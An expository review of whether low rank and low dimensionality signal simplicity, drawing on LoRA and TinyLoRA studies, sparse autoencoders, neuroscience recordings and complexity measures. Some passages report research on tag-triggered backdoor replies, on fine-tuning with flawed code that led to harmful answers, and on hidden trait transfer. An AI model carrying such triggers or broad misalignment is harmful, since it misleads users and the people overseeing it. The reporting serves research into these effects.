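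The link between low rank and dead features is a correlation, and Wang and colleagues say its cause is unresolved. The success of the new starting directions suggests that the problem lies largely in how researchers train the autoencoders, so the dead features don't show that attention outputs are inherently harder to understand than other activations. Low rank can still interfere with a standard interpretability tool, and researchers had to measure the low-rank structure and adapt the tool to it before they could benefit from it.

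## Evidence from low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning adds an update to a model's existing weights, and that update can be tiny. In one case, training just 13 parameters made a language model noticeably better at mathematics. But the update is a short description only for someone who already has the base model, and the frozen weights still do nearly all of the mathematics, so the result is not strong evidence that low rank goes with simplicity.

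### How a small update changes a frozen model

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For an adapter of rank $r$, $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. $A$ computes $r$ weighted sums of the input, and $B$ adds $r$ fixed patterns to the layer's output, each scaled by one of the sums. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

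A small addition can have a large effect because the rest of the model processes it. Suppose a model has two ways to answer a word problem. It states a number immediately if an internal quantity $s$ is negative, and works through the steps if $s$ is positive. An adapter that raises $s$ above zero makes the model work through the steps on every problem, and accuracy may rise sharply. This change takes only a few bits to describe, however many weights the step-by-step routine uses. A language model's output also becomes part of its input, so a small increase in the probability of writing out a first step affects all the text that follows.

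### Description length given the base model

The conditional description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it to someone who already has some other object. For example, someone who has a 500-page book can find any page from its number, which takes about 9 bits, though the page itself may hold 2,000 characters. Someone without the book can't recover the text from the page number.

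For a fine-tuned model, the corresponding relation is

$$L(\text{adapted model}) \le L(\text{base model}) + L(\text{update} \mid \text{base model}),$$

ignoring a few bits for combining the two parts. A small adapter shortens only the last term, but the mechanism behind the new behaviour uses parts of the base model as well. Those parts may have a much shorter description than the full list of weights, but the size of the adapter doesn't reveal how short.

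Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply the same idea to tasks. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. In the conditional version, the program can use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them. The difference is the information the model holds about the task:

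$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

One of their tasks was GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. The three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on it. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. That model's weights take about 512 billion bits at 16 bits each. When the programs used a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights, the best score was 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version.

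The program lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist, and exclude standard software libraries. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure $C(T_\delta)$, the length without a pretrained model, so they can't calculate $I$. Still, the contrast between random and pretrained weights is hard to explain unless the pretrained weights supply most of what the task requires.

Rank is a poor guide even to the conditional length. The shortest programs in the comparison mostly contained a compressed prompt. A prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing any weights, so the update has rank zero. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produce a high-rank update, but a program can rebuild that update by repeating the training, so it only has to store the data. The largest dataset in the study took about 30 million bits, or 0.01 bits for each of the 3 billion weights in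 the smallest model.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised its score from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked answers, reached 83 percent with the same number of parameters. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and supervised fine-tuning reached 84 percent.

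Ordinary LoRA can't be this small. Even at rank one, adapting Llama3-8B takes about 3 million numbers. Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, instead takes its directions from the base model:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the two strongest singular directions of $W$ and their singular values, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. The update to each matrix can have rank two, which is higher than the rank of the adapter with 3 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, that rank-one adapter takes about 48 million bits, while TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take 208. TinyLoRA needs fewer numbers because it reuses the base model's directions and shares numbers between matrices.

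208 bits is 26 bytes, enough to store "show each step then answer" at one byte per character. That instruction could help a pupil who already knows arithmetic, but it doesn't contain any arithmetic. A procedure for solving word problems has to cover English vocabulary, the choice of operations and the calculations, and 26 bytes can't hold even the vocabulary. The 13 numbers also can't be interpreted without the frozen weights, because they specify how much to adjust directions that those weights define.

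Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 percent of their best performance.

The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In a second set of experiments, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8 percent with 13 trained numbers. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore reflect how the experimenters prompted and graded the model. The gain on harder material is more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2 percent.

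Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the features of one sparse autoencoder as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went through reinforcement learning. The features that grew stronger mostly marked layout and notation, such as paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the symbols around formulas. Adding those features' directions to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, about the same as after training (17.5 percent). The share of correct answers in any format changed much less.

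Du and colleagues also collected 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the untrained model solved all 29, and a single try succeeded about 24 percent of the time, so on these problems training made existing solutions more likely. Another 2,000 steps of training did more, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, scored regardless of format, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Du and colleagues count this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

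If the gain from a tiny update depends mostly on the frozen weights, the same kind of update should help some models far more than others. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models. Training four parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 6.9 points. Training up to four parameters changed the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points.

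Morris and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries values for the trained parameters, scores the resulting model, and uses the scores to choose which values to try next. Adjusting a single parameter this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 5.8 points. One number can hardly encode a method for solving competition mathematics, but changing it can make a model use a method it already has more often. Another possible reason for Qwen's large gains, which they mention, is that it may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

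### Rank-one reasoning adapters

An ordinary rank-one adapter has far more than 13 trained numbers, and researchers can inspect it. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained one for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, DeepSeek R1. Their adapter adds a rank-one matrix to each of seven matrices in every layer, 448 in all. It has fewer than 10 million trained numbers, under 0.03 percent of the model's size.

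| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter therefore recovered 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The AIME figure comes from only 30 problems. The base model solved 7 of them, the adapted model 15 and the fully fine-tuned model 18.

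For each token, a rank-one adapter computes one number per matrix, so 448 numbers describe its whole contribution. Ward and colleagues gave a language model the passages where each number was largest and asked it to write a short label for each number. One of the adapter's directions responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Another responded to single-letter variables. The directions responded to mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning more often than ordinary neurons did.

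But only 22 percent of the directions had one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder to split each list of 448 numbers, one for each direction, into a few features from a larger dictionary. About 2,000 features were active, and 62 percent of them had one clear meaning. So reducing each update to a single direction didn't separate the concepts, and the researchers needed a larger set of features to find mostly clear meanings.

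These results support a practical case for low rank. The adapter confines the new behaviour to 448 known places, and researchers can switch off each one to see the effect. Removing the adapters from the feedforward layers did much more damage than removing those from the attention layers. The evidence that the labels describe causes is weaker. When Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model along individual directions, they often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and they call the results inconclusive. Even a correct label for when an adapter acts would not explain what the frozen layers do with its output.

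Reinforcement learning can produce an update dominated by one direction per matrix even when its rank is unrestricted. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took fully trained models and kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, scaled up to the strength of the whole update. These reduced models kept, on average, about 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy. Cai and colleagues suggest that a "surprisingly simple and low-dimensional core mechanism" may govern the training. Their evidence supports this for the change that training makes, but not for the reasoning itself, because the reduced models still contain all of the base model's weights.

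In the same study, supervised fine-tuning produced updates that needed many more directions. Yet Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a rank-one adapter that recovered most of the gain. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that an update found by full training can have a much higher rank than the task needs.

Rank one does have a particular advantage for interpretation. At higher ranks, many different pairs of matrices give the same update, because for any invertible matrix $M$

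$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA).$$

As with rotated axes, there is then no reason to label one set of weighted sums instead of another. At rank one, $M$ is a single number, so only the scale and sign remain free. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, make this point but add that a uniquely defined direction need not be interpretable. Ward and colleagues' 22 percent figure is consistent with this.

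Masiak and colleagues traced a learned behavior to fewer adapter directions by limiting how many the adapter could use at once. They trained models to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a certain tag, then looked for a set of directions that was both necessary and sufficient for that reply. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2b, two adapters each had 64 directions in each of 63 matrices, or 4,032 in total. The set contained about 2,800 directions in an ordinary adapter and about 300 in one that used only the eight most active directions per matrix for each token.

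The sparse adapter needed fewer directions in all 30 matched pairs of training runs, although both runs in each pair had the same nominal rank. As with the subcomponents of pretrained weights, the number of directions used on a single input was more informative than the total. Masiak and colleagues didn't test whether a person could interpret the individual directions.

### What happens when the rank varies

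In two experiments from 2026, the effects of an update did not become easier to predict as its rank fell, whereas they should have if a lower rank made the update simpler in a useful sense.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. Earlier work had shown that such training can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They measured how often this happened at four adapter ranks.

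In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone and asked it for its favourite animal. The table includes their results for wolves, which the second model named in 8.9 percent of answers before training.

| Adapter rank | Harmful answers after training on flawed code | Answers naming a wolf after training on numbers |
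|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 46.3% |

In the first experiment, the lowest-rank update had the broadest side effects. Full fine-tuning had almost none, with about 0.3 percent harmful answers. Drake and Eberstadt interpret this to mean that a low-rank adapter has too little room to build a separate mechanism for writing flawed code. They suggest that training instead strengthens a direction already in the base model that is associated with harmful behaviour in general, because this also helps a little with the task. On this account, the adapter can have low rank because it uses something large already in the base model, which determines the side effects.

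The trend may not be general. It comes from a single training run at each rank, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters didn't show it. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-one adapters, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to the overall amount of learning rather than rank alone. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) points out that comparing ranks doesn't show whether a small adapter lacked capacity or was just harder to train.

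In the second experiment, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank varied by animal, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. At ranks below 64, the strongest singular direction of each adapter matrix was enough to produce most of the effect. But the singular values didn't drop sharply after the first, so an effective rank computed from them would count directions that are hardly needed for the behaviour.

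The behaviour was also hard to interpret, even though it depended mostly on one direction per matrix. The rank-32 model named a wolf in 50.4 percent of answers when its prompt began with "You are Qwen", the standard introduction used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without it. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Neither the rank nor the training data, which consisted entirely of numbers, indicated that the behaviour would depend on the introduction in this way.

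A third study, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026), counted features instead of measuring behaviour. It fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B at ranks from 4 to 32, then used sparse autoencoders trained on the original model to analyse the difference between the adapted and original activations. In a late layer, the average number of active features per token rose by only about 38 percent, from 30 to 42, as rank increased eightfold from 4 to 32. These counts are only a rough guide, because the autoencoders' errors in reconstructing the difference were larger than the difference itself.

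## Evidence from recordings of brain activity

Neuroscientists have debated a similar inference for about two decades. When they began to record from many neurons, they found that a few dimensions described most of the activity, which suggested that the underlying process was simple. Later work attributed much of this low dimensionality to the experiments themselves, and researchers found far more dimensions in larger recordings.

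### A few dimensions for hundreds of neurons

In a typical experiment, an animal repeats a simple task many times while researchers record its neurons. They average each neuron's firing rate over the repetitions. The activity of 100 neurons at any moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the point traces a path during the task. Principal component analysis (PCA), which amounts to a singular value decomposition of the centred data, finds the perpendicular directions along which the activity varies most.

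*A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 20 experiments that recorded brain activity in monkeys, rodents and insects, covering smell, vision, memory and movement. Far fewer dimensions than neurons consistently accounted for a large share of the variance, for example 3 dimensions for 100 neurons and 12 for 993.

Plots of the paths also helped researchers understand what the circuits were doing. In the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, the paths' curvature revealed a way the circuit could weigh evidence differently depending on context. In insects, the paths showed that a smell could be identified from the activity long before the activity reached a steady state. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, accept that low dimensionality implies some underlying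 simplicity, but ask where that simplicity comes from.

### How a simple task limits dimensionality

Their answer starts from the fact that neural activity takes time to change. Suppose a monkey's reach lasts for a time $T$, and the pattern of activity in its motor cortex stays similar over a time $\tau$. The path can then turn in a new direction only so often, and it can explore at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,T/\tau$ dimensions. The same argument applies to the direction of the reach. If activity stays similar over an angle $\Delta$, the full circle of $2\pi$ radians allows at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(2\pi/\Delta)$ dimensions. Multiplying the two limits gives what Gao and Ganguli call the neuronal task complexity:

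$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}.$$

Gao and colleagues proved that the participation ratio of the averaged activity can't exceed the lower of this limit and the number of recorded neurons. They then calculated the limit for two monkeys that reached towards eight targets.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
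| Task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

For monkey H, a 600-millisecond reach with a $\tau$ of 126 milliseconds allows about 3.8 dimensions, and a $\Delta$ of 1.82 radians allows about 2.75. Multiplying the two gives the limit of 10.5. Discarding two-thirds of this monkey's neurons barely changed the measured dimensionality, but analysing shorter stretches of the reach lowered it. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would not raise the measured dimensionality above the limit.

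Gao and colleagues conclude that the neural activity is as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow. This conclusion fits monkey H, whose activity reached about two-thirds of that limit, better than monkey G, whose activity reached just over half. Gao and colleagues also show that a random smooth surface with no other structure reaches the limit. Dimensionality near the limit is therefore not evidence of a simple mechanism, even when it is far below the number of neurons.

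The limit also depends on the recorded activity, which determines $\tau$ and $\Delta$. A circuit with slower activity has a lower limit on the same task. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli likewise describes dimensionality as a product of both the task and the way the brain encodes it. The dimensionality of the activity can also be far below the limit. Gao and colleagues give the example of a fast network whose connections amplify a few directions and suppress the rest. Low dimensionality would then be informative about the circuit, but a researcher would have to compare it with the limit to know this.

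### High dimensionality in the mouse cortex

When an experiment uses separate stimuli instead of a continuous task, the measured dimensionality cannot exceed the number of stimuli. Researchers can therefore detect high-dimensional responses only if they use many stimuli and record many neurons. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They showed each image at least twice and counted only the variation that recurred, which excludes random noise.

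*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that the responses had about 1,000 linear dimensions. With only 32 images or striped patterns, the same method gave about 30, as expected from the limit.

Stringer and colleagues also found that the variance along the $n$th strongest direction was roughly proportional to $1/n$. The variance therefore has no sharp drop separating a few important directions from the rest, so the measured dimensionality depends heavily on the formula used. For 1,000 directions that follow the rule exactly, the participation ratio is about 34 and the effective rank of the covariance matrix is about 180.

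They interpret the rule as a compromise. Activity carries more information if its variance is spread evenly over many directions. But if the variance falls off more slowly than $1/n$, tiny changes to an image can cause large changes in the response.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, dispute Stringer and colleagues' estimate. In simulations where the true rate was known, the earlier method underestimated how quickly the variance falls off. Their own method, applied to the same mouse recordings, found that the variance of the weaker directions falls about 20 percent more steeply than the $1/n$ rule implies. They conclude that the responses have fewer dimensions than that estimate suggested, with the ten strongest directions accounting for about 30 percent of the variation and weaker directions for the rest.

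Their results partly support the idea that strong directions are easier to understand. In the paper's published version (2025), models of the visual cortex predicted activity along the strong directions more than 25 percent better than they predicted single-neuron activity. Some of these directions tracked familiar features, such as edge orientation, but no classic model explained others that were just as reliable.

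The largest recordings come from Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons reveal unbounded scaling*. The mice had no task and moved spontaneously. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour, but the total number of dimensions kept growing as the researchers included more neurons. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports that thousands of dimensions had reliable signals, and that more than 90 percent of them had no connection to movement or sensory input. The researchers don't know what these signals do. Someone who kept only the 16 behavioural dimensions would be able to describe the mice's movements without noticing that half of the variance was missing.

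Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, seem to contradict this. They estimate that dimensionality in the mouse visual cortex levels off by a few thousand neurons. But they use the participation ratio, which for $N$ neurons equals

$$\frac{N}{1 + v^2 + (N-1)(m^2+s^2)}.$$

Here $v$ measures how unequal the neurons' variances are, while $m$ and $s$ are the average and the spread of the covariances between neurons, all relative to the average variance. As $N$ grows, the ratio approaches $1/(m^2+s^2)$. If $m$ is negligible and $s$ is 0.1, the ratio can't exceed 100 however many neurons there are. Both results can be correct, because weak directions hardly affect the ratio but are each counted in full when researchers count every dimension that has a reliable signal.

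The mice in Dahmen and colleagues' study saw only a grey screen, so a simple task can't explain the low dimensionality of their neural activity. The researchers attribute it to strong connections within the local circuit. In this case, dimensionality indicates how strongly the circuit's neurons affect one another, but not what the circuit computes.

Two populations can also have the same dimensionality but differently shaped activity. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues compare a population with variances of 7, 7 and 1 along its main directions to one with variances of 9, 3 and 3. Both have a participation ratio of about 2.27, but the first varies mainly along two directions, equally in each, while the second varies mostly along one.

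### The grid-cell torus

Grid cells show how one population of neurons can have several dimensionalities at once. These cells help an animal keep track of where it is. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular grid. The cells belong to groups called modules, within which the grids have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded hundreds of these cells in rats, including 149 from a single module.

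| What one counts | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Recorded cells | 149 |
| Linear directions (embedding dimension) | about 6 |
| Coordinates on the surface (intrinsic dimension) | 2 |

The intrinsic dimension is 2 because the grid repeats. When the rat moves one grid spacing, the module returns to the same state, so the rat's position along each of two axes behaves like an angle. Two angles specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

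The six linear directions also follow from the grid. A triangular grid is approximately the sum of three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another. Each set can be shifted by changing the mix of one sine wave and one cosine wave, so three sets require six waves. Every cell's activity is then a weighted sum of the same six waves, so recording more cells from the module adds no new directions.

Gardner and colleagues kept the six strongest components and tested the shape of the activity by counting its holes. In all six modules, the activity had the two independent loops and one enclosed cavity of a torus. The torus remained when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track, and it appeared in most modules during sleep, when the rats weren't moving through space. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus even in mice that could only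 run forwards or backwards on a wheel. The neural activity had more dimensions than the behaviour, so the second dimension must come from the circuit.

*The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) finds that rhythmic activity plays a key role in the appearance of the torus, so the torus may depend partly on the timing of the cells' activity.

The torus found in grid cell activity is probably the best case in neuroscience for the link between low dimensionality and understanding, but researchers needed more than the number of dimensions, since a sphere and a flat sheet are also two-dimensional. The result is easy to interpret because a theory of how grid cells connect to one another had predicted a torus, and because each point on the torus corresponds to positions in the room.

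### Perich's "red herring"

*Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) uses grid cells to argue that much of the dispute over high and low dimensionality is about definitions. A printed page folded into an origami crane is a two-dimensional sheet in a three-dimensional shape. A person needs the three-dimensional description to find the crane's wings but has to unfold the paper to read the text. Similarly, describing the activity of 1,000 neurons might take 900 linear components even if the activity has a much simpler curved structure.

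Perich still considers it useful to measure dimensionality. The number of linear components matters for models of the brain and for devices that read its signals. The two coordinates on the torus are best for working out where the animal is, and the torus's shape is relevant to how other brain regions could use the grid cells' activity. But Perich objects to treating any one of these numbers as a full measure of a computation's complexity, since researchers could then argue about whether activity is high- or low-dimensional without studying the process that produces it.

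Definitions can't settle every disagreement, however. Pospisil and Pillow analysed the same recordings as Stringer and colleagues, and both groups measured variance along linear directions. They disagree about how to estimate that variance from noisy data, and one estimate is closer to the truth than the other.

### A microprocessor as a test case

It is hard to check whether an analysis of brain activity is correct, because nobody fully knows how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I. They used a simulation to record the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors as it started up three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

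For a chip running Space Invaders, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals of known purpose. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, which keeps its operations in step. Another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Neuroscientists often treat this kind of match as evidence that a brain region represents a variable.

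The matches were real, but they didn't reveal how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the circuit that adds two numbers. That circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, and those are made of transistors. The six components revealed none of this hierarchy. The clock is easy to find because it affects activity across the chip, much as easy features took up most of the variance in the small networks described earlier.

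Other methods were more misleading. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. A researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, when they perform basic operations that any program could use.

Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the failure of dimensionality reduction. They used only three games and only the start-up phase, so their data left out much of what the chip can do. Their method was linear, although transistors are nonlinear, and it could not represent a hierarchy. Better methods and a wider range of programs might therefore give better results. They also warn against generalizing too freely between chips and brains, which differ in many ways. Still, a chip with one type of transistor, no noise and a complete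 wiring diagram should be easier to analyze than a brain.

### What brains and artificial networks can each show

Recordings, unlike artificial networks, can show whether low-dimensional structure occurs in circuits that evolved. An artificial network's low rank may come from weight decay or from a limit that a researcher set in advance. Such choices don't explain the structure in rats' grid cells, whose activity lay on the same surface in different animals, in different surroundings and during sleep.

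Researchers can use artificial networks to test hypotheses that recordings alone can't confirm. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, shifted their small network's activity along a weak direction and confirmed that the network used that direction. The same test would be far harder for the thousands of unexplained dimensions in the mouse cortex. Researchers can also retrain an artificial network from a different starting point, or run it on inputs that an animal would never encounter.

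Gao and Ganguli pointed out in 2015 that complete access to an artificial network isn't enough to understand it. They suggested a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For a neural network, that would mean predicting some of its behaviour without running it. If the network is artificial, a researcher can then run it to check the prediction.

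## Measures that test understanding more directly

Following Feynman's standard, we can test an explanation directly by giving it to someone and seeing whether they can predict what the network will do. Such tests need volunteers and time, so researchers have also looked for computable measures that come closer to measuring understanding than effective rank does.

| Measure | What it counts | Link to human understanding | How it can mislead |
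|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | directions, weighted by strength | no direct test | ignores what the directions mean |
| Description length in a learned dictionary | bits needed to list the active features | researchers' impressions of the features | covers activations at one place, not the steps between layers |
| Local learning coefficient | how precisely the weights must be set | no direct test | gives a random table and a constant one the same value |
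| Code matched to human difficulty | bits, in a code chosen to follow difficulty | assumed when choosing the code | fails if the assumption is wrong |
| Weight sparsity | nonzero weights | short written rules that hold on new text | rules cover when a weight matters, not what it computes |
| Prediction test | correct predictions by people | direct | people can predict well and still miss errors |
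| Intervention test | predicted effects that occur | indirect | many explanations can pass |

### Description length in a learned dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to a friend. The friend receives the dictionary once and then, for each activation, a list of the active features and their strengths. As in the count for APD's components, a list of $k$ features out of $D$, with $B$ bits per strength, takes at most about

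$$k\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}.$$

For example, one published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Listing the active features and their strengths, at 7 bits per strength, takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The autoencoder's dictionary gives the shorter description even though it has 33 times as many directions as the activation space, so counting directions would rank the two in the wrong order.

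The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder because the autoencoder loses about 7 percent of the variance. The comparison also omits the dictionary, which takes about 307 million bits at 16 bits per number. The shorter lists save that many bits only after about 77,000 tokens.

A dictionary can also be too sparse. If it had one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature would be active at a time, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in their formula; adding them gives 2,006. The ordinary autoencoder's list is shorter than either total.

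They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of many sizes, matched them for accuracy on test images and compared their description lengths. Small dictionaries contained dots and fragments, which suit almost any digit, but each image needs many of them. Very large dictionaries contained features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Each image needs fewer of these, but identifying each one takes more bits. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes.

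A dictionary of intermediate size can give the shortest description. In an invented example, each piece takes 5 bits for its strength, plus the bits needed to identify it in the dictionary. Then 60 fragments from a dictionary of 64 take 660 bits, and 12 strokes from a dictionary of 512 take 168. If larger pieces reduce the number needed only to 10 but require a dictionary of 65,536, the total rises to 210.

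A person describing how to draw a 7 might also name strokes. But Ayonrinde and colleagues collected no ratings from people, so they rely on their own reading of the pictures as evidence that the shortest description is the most understandable.

Description length can favor different features than sparsity does. Suppose features $A$ and $B$ are each present half the time, independently of each other. Coding them as two yes-or-no signals takes 2 bits, with one feature active on average. An autoencoder could instead learn three features, "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both". An average of 0.75 of these are active, so a sparsity penalty favors them, but coding the three signals separately takes 2.43 bits. If $A$ and $B$ almost always occur together, the three-signal code is shorter than the two-signal code. It takes about 1.57 bits if both are present 45 percent of the time and each is present alone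 5 percent of the time.

Besides a short description, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations, a property they call independent additivity. Without it, someone studying 25,000 features might have to consider about 312 million pairs. Their dictionaries have this property when reconstructing an activation, because the features are added together. But the next nonlinear layer can still combine them nonlinearly, as the crosscoder experiments showed, and the description length of the activations doesn't include that step.

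### The local learning coefficient

A second approach measures how precisely a trained network's weights need to be set. Some small changes to the weights ruin the network's predictions, while others make no difference. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

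With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the allowed range of $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. If the loss is $w^4$, the range shrinks more slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls, and $\lambda$ is ¼. If the loss doesn't depend on $w$ at all, $\lambda$ is 0. Making the tolerance $\varepsilon$ 16 times stricter requires two more bits of precision in the first case, one in the second and none in the third. If every weight in a network affects the loss as in the first case, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. Degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights without changing the loss, can lower $\lambda$.

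In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the coefficient to MDL. They prove that, under certain conditions, a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by about $\lambda \log n$ for $n$ data points, so each doubling of the data adds about $\lambda$ bits to this excess. They also suggest, with a less formal argument, that storing a network with $d$ weights to within a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ bits per weight.

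They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values, then found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This limit is generous, since a rise that large typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 39 percent, but other limits gave similar results. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, and the linear fit accounted for 98 percent of the variation.

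This is good evidence that the coefficient tracks compressibility, with some reservations. Both quantities rise during training, so a close fit within one training run is weaker evidence than a fit across unrelated models would be. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values, not for the number itself. Urdshals and colleagues add that the estimates are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers.

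Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify three obstacles to using the coefficient for interpretation:

- Two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions, and the coefficient treats them as equivalent.
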